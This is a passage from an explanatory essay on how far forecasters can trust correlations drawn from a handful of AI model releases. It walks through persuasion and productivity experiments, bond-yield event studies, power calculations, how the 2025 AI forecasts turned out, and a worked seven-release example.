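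The *reward model* in the table is a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much compute to train.

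Post-training and prompting mattered at least as much as a tenfold increase in scale. Across all 17 models, the gain per tenfold increase was 1.59 points. At that rate, matching the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o would take about 160 times as much compute. This comparison assumes that the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, which only OpenAI can confirm.

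Even for the ten open models, part of the slope may come from differences between the two model families rather than from scale. The families were trained on different data, and the two models with the most compute were both Llama models. To rule this out, researchers would have to train models of several sizes from scratch on the same data.

The same experiments show that a large number of participants helps little if the correlation itself has few points. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight different persuasion prompts and compared the average number of factual claims under each prompt with how far opinions moved. The correlation across the eight prompts was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. They assigned the prompts at random, but a prompt that produces more claims may also change the tone or quality of the argument, so the correlation doesn't show that the claims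 themselves persuaded people.

In one study of persuasion, the more persuasive models and prompts also tended to produce more false claims, which might suggest that falsehoods persuade. To test this, the researchers told one model to make information up. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but persuasiveness didn't rise (the estimate was −0.73 points, p = 0.16). The increase in false claims was small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product and not what made the models persuasive.

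### Assigning models to workers at random

METR's studies of developers compared work with and without AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) also compared models with each other. Each of 300 professional translators received one of 13 models or no AI, then translated short texts that took about ten minutes each. Across the AI users' 1,392 tasks, a tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with 51 seconds less per task, or 12.3% of the average. The standard error of 15.7 seconds gives a 95% interval from 20 to 82 seconds.

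Translators were randomly assigned to models, so the groups should not have differed systematically in skill. Differences in their speed therefore estimate the effect of using one model instead of another. But training compute was not randomly assigned to the models. A model trained with more compute may also be newer, or come from a company with better data and more experienced staff. The claim that compute drives productivity still rests on 13 models, however many translators take part.

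The published standard error appears to treat the tasks as independent, although each model accounts for about 107 of them and any peculiarity of the model affects them all. If such peculiarities account for a share ρ of the variance in task times, and the models have equal numbers of tasks, the standard error for the compute slope should be larger by a factor of

√(1 + 106ρ)

The slope is 3.24 times its published standard error. If ρ is 1%, that ratio falls to 2.26, barely above the 2.20 needed for significance at the 5% level with 13 models. If ρ is 5%, it falls to 1.29. More translators per model would hardly help in that case, but more models would.

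In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a similar trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali found that each year of model progress reduced task time by 8%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 15%.

This figure combines the difference between older and newer models with the difference between using AI and not using it, because the fit treats the control group, who had no AI, as though they had used a model from November 2022. On average, AI users were about 9% faster than the control group, although that difference was not statistically significant. Suppose all models saved the same 9%, and the sample consisted of three equal groups: one without AI, counted as month 0, one with a model from month 12, and one with a model from month 24. A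 line fitted to these groups would show task times falling by 4.6% a year, even though the newer model was no better than the older one.

The compute slope, estimated from the 316 AI users without the control group, is much less certain. A tenfold increase in compute went with about 6% less time, but the 95% interval ran from 16% less to 6% more. Merali nevertheless attributes 56% of yearly progress to compute and the other 44% to better algorithms. Compute's share is the compute slope times the yearly growth of compute, divided by total progress. Using the ends of the slope's interval instead gives a share anywhere from about −50% to 170%. The trial therefore gives almost no information about the split, even before we allow for the small number of models.

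Its results on quality are more informative. On analytical tasks, when the models worked alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute. When people used the models, the change was −0.03 points (interval −0.33 to 0.27). The best models scored about 6 alone, but people using them handed in work that scored about 4.3. Extrapolating from the models' own scores would have predicted a gain in quality that did not appear in the finished work.

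This doesn't happen in every job. In the translation trial, grades improved by 0.25 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Participants in the later trial used a chat window with limited access to other tools, so the result may also be out of date for systems that carry out whole tasks.

Merali uses the 8% figure to forecast that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. Replacing 8% with the ends of its interval, and changing nothing else, gives forecasts from 10% to 34%. The forecast also starts from an 81% gain in earnings per minute, although average task time fell by less than a tenth. Averaging earnings per minute gives a lot of weight to people who finish very quickly, which probably explains much of the gap.

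### Bond yields around release dates

Researchers can't randomize the dates of model releases, but they can compare the days around releases with other days. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) does this for US government bonds. Its event study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

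A shared trend adds little over a short window. If yields rise by half a point a year, the trend adds 1.5 points over three years but only about 0.06 over 30 trading days. It adds the same amount to windows without a release, so comparing windows with and without a release cancels it.

The cancellation is incomplete if the trend changes. Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so a general fall in yields that year would make release windows look unusual. The windows also overlap. The wider ones run from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after and total 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that lets one day belong to several windows and adds up the estimated effects.

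Their main test suits small samples because it doesn't assume that the estimate is normally distributed. They drew fake release dates at random 5,000 times, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, and repeated the whole analysis each time. If labs' release dates are as good as random within a year and unrelated to yields, the real dates are equivalent to one more draw. The real estimate then has a 5% chance of falling among the most extreme 5% of estimates, whether there are 30 releases or 10.

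Labs may time their releases in response to each other, which would break the assumption of random dates. A second test keeps the real dates and shifts the yield series by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It allows for any pattern in the release dates, but it assumes that daily changes in yields behave the same way throughout the period. It also requires data from well after each release, so only 22 of the dates remain.

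For the narrower window, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, the p-value was 0.039 with random dates and 0.080 with shifted yields. For the wider window, the p-values were 0.13 and 0.15. These p-values are corrected for testing bonds of many maturities, but not for trying two windows. Doubling the smaller p-value in each test corrects for that and gives 0.08 with random dates and 0.16 with shifted yields, so the evidence from all 30 releases together is only moderate.

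The evidence is stronger when Andrews and Farboodi account for how each release changed expectations about AI, measured by the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.030 from the two tests in the narrow window. The rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in ten-year Treasury yields was 0.50 across the 30 releases in the narrow window, but only 0.15 in the wide one. Noise from other news may explain the drop, but a result that depends this much on the window deserves some caution.

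Short windows can still include other news. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out each of the 4,525 possible sets of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, although removing certain sets of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant. The result also held at long maturities when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

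Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Some outsiders get early access to models, but METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release. Leaks may explain the early fall, but so may other events that influenced both yields and forecasts.

Even if the releases did cause the fall, the reason is unclear. Investors who expect rapid growth have less reason to save, which should raise interest rates. Fear of extinction should raise them too. In a standard model of bond prices, the fall means that each release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, this would add up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, respectively. Andrews and Farboodi accept that such changes seem surprisingly large and that the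 model's assumptions are implausible.

The paper discusses several alternative explanations. AI may enrich people who own shares while making those who rely on safe bonds poorer, so that the second group wants to save more. Gains may also go to wealthy people who save most of them, which would increase demand for bonds and lower yields. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

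None of these explains why yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts back. Forecasts on a different Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, suggest that even those releases were slightly good news on average. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the yields whether investors expect AI to make most people richer.

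### Experiments on the returns to AI research

Whether AI could accelerate its own development depends on the *returns to research*, r. Doubling research input multiplies the efficiency of AI software (how much a system can do with a given amount of training compute) by 2^r. Once AI systems do the research, better software provides more research input. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and nothing else limits progress, and more time if r is below 1.

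When inputs and efficiency both grow steadily, we can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. Suppose that a company's computing power for research grows 3.7-fold a year, its staff grows 2.3-fold, and software efficiency triples. These are rough values for the leading companies since 2022. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, then

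r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

Small changes move r across the threshold. Companies also use ideas from universities, where research input has probably grown more slowly. If counting universities lowered the growth of total input from 1.15 to 0.9, r would be 1.2. If input growth stayed at 1.15 but efficiency only doubled each year, r would be 0.6.

The choice of model matters even more than the data. If AI multiplies research labour but the supply of computing power stays fixed, only a third of the effect remains with the weights above, so r would have to exceed 3 before progress became self-reinforcing. Past data can't show how easily labour could replace computing power, because the two grew together, as capability and revenue did in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

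Some researchers therefore argue for experiments that change one input at a time. One proposal is to randomly assign researchers computing budgets of different sizes and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. If the groups with small budgets did nearly as well, a shortage of computing power would be less of a limit. But individual researchers differ a great deal, which makes the effect of computing power harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the experiment would need about 63 people in each, all working long enough to produce results. It would also measure how people cope with less computing power, and AI systems doing the same research might cope differently.

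Another proposed study would measure how much of the progress in software comes from better training data. Researchers could train models on all four combinations of old and new algorithms with old and new data. If most of the gain came from the data, automating the search for better algorithms would speed up progress less than the efficiency trend suggests.

The cost depends almost entirely on the largest models. If researchers train all four combinations at four scales, each with ten times the compute of the last, the total is about 4.4 times the cost of one training run at the largest scale. The study would therefore cost about 4.4% as much as a frontier training run if its largest models used 1% of a frontier model's compute. Using frontier-scale models would raise the cost to more than four frontier training runs, which very few companies could afford.

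The main objection to the cheaper version is that its results may not carry over to the frontier. Suppose a new algorithm is 2 times as efficient as the old one in the smallest runs, 1.8 times as efficient with 10 times the compute, and 1.6 times as efficient with 100 times the compute. If the ratio keeps falling by 0.2 with each tenfold increase in compute, the advantage will disappear after three more increases. If the ratio levels off above 1, the algorithm will remain useful at the frontier.

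## What a forecaster should ask for before relying on such a correlation

Few forecasters can run experiments like these, so most have to decide what to do with a correlation someone else published. How much evidence they should ask for depends on what they want to claim.

A forecaster who wants to describe how two quantities moved together needs a list of every model, the rule that decided which ones went on the chart, and an uncertainty interval for the correlation coefficient. The list should include the models left off the chart, because the steady rise in hallucination rates that the press reported in 2025 is no longer steady once one omitted model, o3-mini, is included.

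The forecaster also needs a prediction interval for the next value, and the results from other starting dates and other curves that fit about as well. At least one forecast based on the correlation, dated before anyone knew the outcome, should have come closer to that outcome than extrapolating from release dates alone. One success is weak evidence, because two equally good methods would each come closer half the time. Five in a row would happen by luck only 3% of the time.

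The claim that capability drives revenue needs still more evidence. The two should still be correlated after the shared trend is removed, for example in a partial correlation, and capability should rise before revenue does. There should be an explanation of how capability raises revenue, and it should imply other visible effects, such as heavier use by the customers who switched to the new model. There should also be an intervention or a natural experiment. If a regulator delays a launch in some countries by three months and revenue there picks up three months late, that is much better evidence than data from another release.

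### Testing a score against the calendar

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on past data in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next. For record-setting models, predicting benchmark scores from the date alone gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. They also tried predicting a capability score from the date, then benchmark scores from the capability score. This reduced the error to 9.5 points when the capability score was a rating from public votes, and to 8.2 points when it was the main factor common to several benchmarks.

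The improvement didn't come from knowing anything more about the future models. With t as the date and z as the capability score, the direct method fits the logistic curve σ(at + b). The indirect method fits z = ct + d and then

σ(ez + f) = σ(ec·t + ed + f)

which is the same kind of curve in t. What differs is the data used to fit it. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the link between score and benchmark to all the models available, but the date-only curve just to the record-setters. That is a good reason to use a capability score, and it has nothing to do with what drives what. An extra step can also do harm. When they started from training compute instead of the date, adding the public ratings raised the error from 11.9 points to 19.7. All these errors are noisy, because there were few record-setting models to test on.

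*RehearsalBench* (2026) compares how 12 models rank on a benchmark with how they rank at predicting the results of real changes at companies. The rank correlation was 0.92 and met all five criteria the researchers had set in advance. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered it to 0.73, which still met the criterion. The benchmark also ordered pairs of models more accurately than two other low-cost predictors: the models' prices, which were right for 67% of pairs, and a popular public ranking, which was right for 60%. A reader needs those comparisons to tell whether the benchmark was worth running.

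### How many releases?

The usual answer comes from a power calculation. An estimated correlation is significant at the 5% level if, on Fisher's scale, it lies more than 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96/√(n − 3), from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors out. Solving for n gives

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / atanh r]² + 3

A true correlation of 0.5 therefore needs about 29 independent points, 0.7 needs 14, and 0.9 needs 7.

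Seven releases are needed just to show that a correlation isn't zero, and two rising quantities will almost certainly pass that test. In the earlier example with three correlations of 0.97, five releases would be enough to detect the raw correlation, but detecting the partial correlation of 0.49 would take 31 (using 4 instead of 3 in the formula). At four record-setting models a year, 31 releases would take nearly eight years.

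Successive releases also count for less than independent points, even after removing the trend, because a model that is unusually good for its date tends to be followed by another. If such departures carry over from one release to the next with a correlation of φ in both series, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent points is

n × (1 − φ²) / (1 + φ²)

Fourteen releases are equivalent to about 6.6 independent points if φ is 0.6, and to only about 3 if φ is 0.8. Seven releases are too few to estimate φ, so the formula is more useful for judging how bad the problem could be than for correcting it.

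*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) recommends using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of ability, to judge whether two benchmarks agree. Across random sets of the smallest size tested, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) had a standard deviation of nearly 0.25. For one pair of benchmarks, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared. Agreement was also lower among models of similar rank, which is a problem for anyone comparing only the current leaders.

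Ten models is a minimum, and any single correlation estimated from ten is still imprecise. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) followed the advice and used 15 models to compare nine tests of persuasion. It estimates that the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so two unrelated tests could easily show a correlation of 0.4.

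*At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) recommends much larger samples for psychology studies, about 250 people. This advice is based on simulations of correlations around 0.2, which are typical of personality research. It took 238 people before the estimated correlation had an 80% chance of staying within 0.1 of its true value. In one of Schönbrodt and Perugini's own datasets, the correlation was 0.69 after 20 participants (p < 0.001) and 0.26 after 274.

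Stronger correlations stabilize in smaller samples. A true correlation of 0.7 needed 65 people, or 20 if errors of up to 0.2 were acceptable, though 20 was also the smallest sample simulated. According to nicebread's *corEvol*, which holds the corrected code, a misplaced parenthesis made the original program measure the tolerance on the ordinary scale of r instead of Fisher's. On Fisher's scale, the required sample is about 260 people whatever the true correlation. According to the correction to the paper, the ordinary scale is the better choice anyway, so the original figures remain valid.

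These recommendations differ because they serve different purposes. Seven points can be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.9 from zero. With ten models, agreement between benchmarks doesn't depend too much on which models were included. A sample of 250 people is enough to estimate the size of a weak correlation precisely. None of the three calculations accounts for a shared trend or for models beyond the range of the data.

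### The case for using sparse data

Almost no correlation over AI releases meets these standards. The AI Futures Project replies that people have to make decisions about AI before better data is available. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that people who extrapolate trends and build models will be less unprepared than those who wait. The alternatives it considers are relying on experts, who are nowhere near a consensus, and relying on intuition, which the group guesses has a worse record than extrapolating trends. Someone who rejects a correlation based on seven data points still has to plan for next year, and may end up using a hunch based on even less evidence.

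The group also argues that the length of a trend is evidence that it will continue, and uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The rule assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, in which case the chance that it continues for at least k times its present age is 1/(1 + k). So a trend that has held for three years has a 75% chance of lasting another year, a 50% chance of lasting three more, and a 25% chance of lasting nine more.

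The rule's weak point is its reliance on the trend's age. METR's time horizons have risen since 2019, but the faster rate dates only from about 2024, so under the rule the faster rate should last less than half as long as the overall rise. People also tend to notice trends when they are most striking, rather than at random moments. Still, the rule is a sensible guard against both dismissing a steady trend and extending it for decades. The group says it wouldn't confidently extrapolate the METR trend for thirty years.

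A forecaster can also give a weak signal a little weight instead of discarding it. In December 2025, AI Futures Project gave some weight to a very crude method, though it trusted its capability model more. The crude method started with AI revenue of about $20 billion and extended its 4.1-fold annual growth until revenue reached $100 trillion at the end of 2031. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise accepts that METR's trend has flaws but calls it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting automated coding.

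I find no good answer to the point about waiting.

Forecasts made for 2025 offer some evidence on the separate question of whether trends based on few data points predict well enough to be relied on.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each quantity, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

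| Question | Value around the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
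| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts support the defence of sparse data. Two medians were almost exact, and the 80% intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks. But the 684 intervals were tested against only five outcomes, so this average is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks.

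FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards around 10% above it. Respondents seem to have overreacted slightly to one model, but reacting made their forecasts much better. Based on the written explanations, Epoch AI thinks many people's Cybench forecasts were too low partly because they didn't extrapolate the existing trend.

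Pimpale and colleagues made a mechanical forecast for January 2026 from release dates and public ratings. Their forecast for the best available setups was 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, close to the survey's 88% and 62%. The forecast came out in February 2025, a little after the survey closed, so the comparison isn't quite even. But it suggests that human judgement added little to a fitted curve on these two tests, and that both methods can miss in the same direction.

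Revenue is the real counterexample, because the outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast. Two errors of about equal size explain the miss. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times the figure shown. Revenue then grew 4.75-fold, while the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which accounts for the other factor of 1.4. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had predicted only about $17 billion. So people who were nearly right about benchmarks were wrong by almost a factor of two about revenue, which is a reason to be wary of using a fitted line to predict one from the other.

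AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents' median date for AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task was 2030, and that their accuracy in forecasting benchmarks would "naively" suggest the world is on track for it. The survey gives little support for that inference, because respondents who expected such AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than those who expected it later. We therefore can't tell from the results which group is right about the longer term.

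Grading a forecast also requires a precise record of it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* finds that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory it had published, which contained an error. Both comparisons are informative, but only the published trajectory was a forecast that readers could have used.

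### Giving a weak correlation some weight

A forecaster can keep extrapolation by date as her baseline and mix in the forecast based on capability. Suppose the typical errors of the two are σ_d and σ_c, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. If neither forecast is biased, the weight on the capability forecast that makes the average most accurate is

w = (σ_d² − ρσ_dσ_c) / (σ_d² + σ_c² − 2ρσ_dσ_c)

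The weight on the capability forecast falls to zero when ρ, the correlation between its errors and the baseline's, reaches σ_d/σ_c. A capability forecast with errors 1.5 times as large as the baseline's is therefore useless once ρ reaches 0.67, which could easily happen when both sets of errors come from the same few releases. Adding more models to the mixture helps only if their errors differ.

The AI Futures Project combines its three methods in a weighted mixture of their probability distributions, with each author choosing the weights (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). If one method points to 2028 and another to 2034, the mixture keeps both possibilities, while averaging the dates gives 2031, a year that may be unlikely under both methods.

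A forecaster should also ask what period the baseline trend covers. In January 2026, Cotra forecast an ECI of 169 for the end of the year, almost exactly the leading score of 154 plus one year's growth at 15.5 points. She also forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours on METR's measure. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 would have given about 40 hours with the doubling time METR soon published for the period since 2023, and about 20 hours with the one for the period since 2019. Within weeks she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

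It also helps to write down beforehand what would change the weights. Kokotajlo did this usefully in December 2025, when he said that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and twofold or less for later ones. But in the first quarter of 2026 he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change brings the forecast forward by about six months without any new data point on the trend. He may well have been right to make it, but changing a threshold after the data arrive makes a forecast harder to test.

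### A claim about seven releases, checked

Suppose a company releases a record-setting model every four months, with these results:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 129 | 137 | 139 | 145 | 151 | 153 | 161 |
| Annualised revenue ($ billion) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

Its next model, due in four months, scores 170 in internal tests. An analyst reports that capability and the logarithm of revenue have a correlation of 0.99, concludes that capability drives revenue, and predicts revenue of $23 billion after the launch. A forecaster who asks for the evidence described above would get these answers:

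| What to ask for | Answer |
|---|---|
| Models and selection rule | Seven record-setters out of 11 models; with revenue rising each time, the rank correlation had to be 1 |
| Interval for r | 0.95 to 1.00, if the releases were independent |
| Prediction interval (95%) | $15 billion to $35 billion |
| Other windows and curves | $26 billion from the last four releases; $26 billion from a quadratic |
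| Forecast from the date alone | $16 billion, with an interval of $12 billion to $22 billion |
| Test on releases 5, 6 and 7, using only earlier ones | Typical error of 19% from capability, 13% from the date |
| Correlation with the date held fixed | 0.41, with an interval of −0.60 to 0.92 |
| Order in time | Unknown, because the company reports revenue only at each release |
| Mechanism | Plausible: customers give better models more work |
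| Intervention or natural experiment | None |

The description is sound if the analyst says that four models are missing. The forecast is less secure, because the date alone fits the seven revenue figures slightly better than capability does (an R² of 0.991 against 0.984) and was more accurate on two of the three held-back releases. The claim that capability drives revenue has almost no support beyond the plausible mechanism. If the partial correlation really is 0.41, showing that it isn't zero would take about 45 independent releases in total, or nearly 13 more years at three releases a year.

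The capability forecast could still deserve some weight. On the three held-back releases, its errors had a correlation of about 0.59 with those of the date-only forecast, and the formula gives it a weight of 14%. Three errors are too few to estimate that weight well, so the forecaster might choose 30%, a compromise between 14% and equal weights. The mixture then has a 95% interval of about $12 billion to $30 billion.

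She can also work out now how the result should change that weight. Revenue of $19 billion would be about equally probable under both forecasts, so the weight should stay at 30%. Strictly applied, Bayes' rule would cut it to 4% if revenue were $16 billion and raise it to 94% if revenue were $25 billion. Those changes are too large for a single release, because each forecast assumes that its own line is the right shape and that nothing else, such as the company's prices, has changed. Taking the square root of the likelihood ratio is a crude way to allow for this, and gives 11% and 73% instead. She should record these figures before the launch, along with the date she will check revenue and the source she will use.
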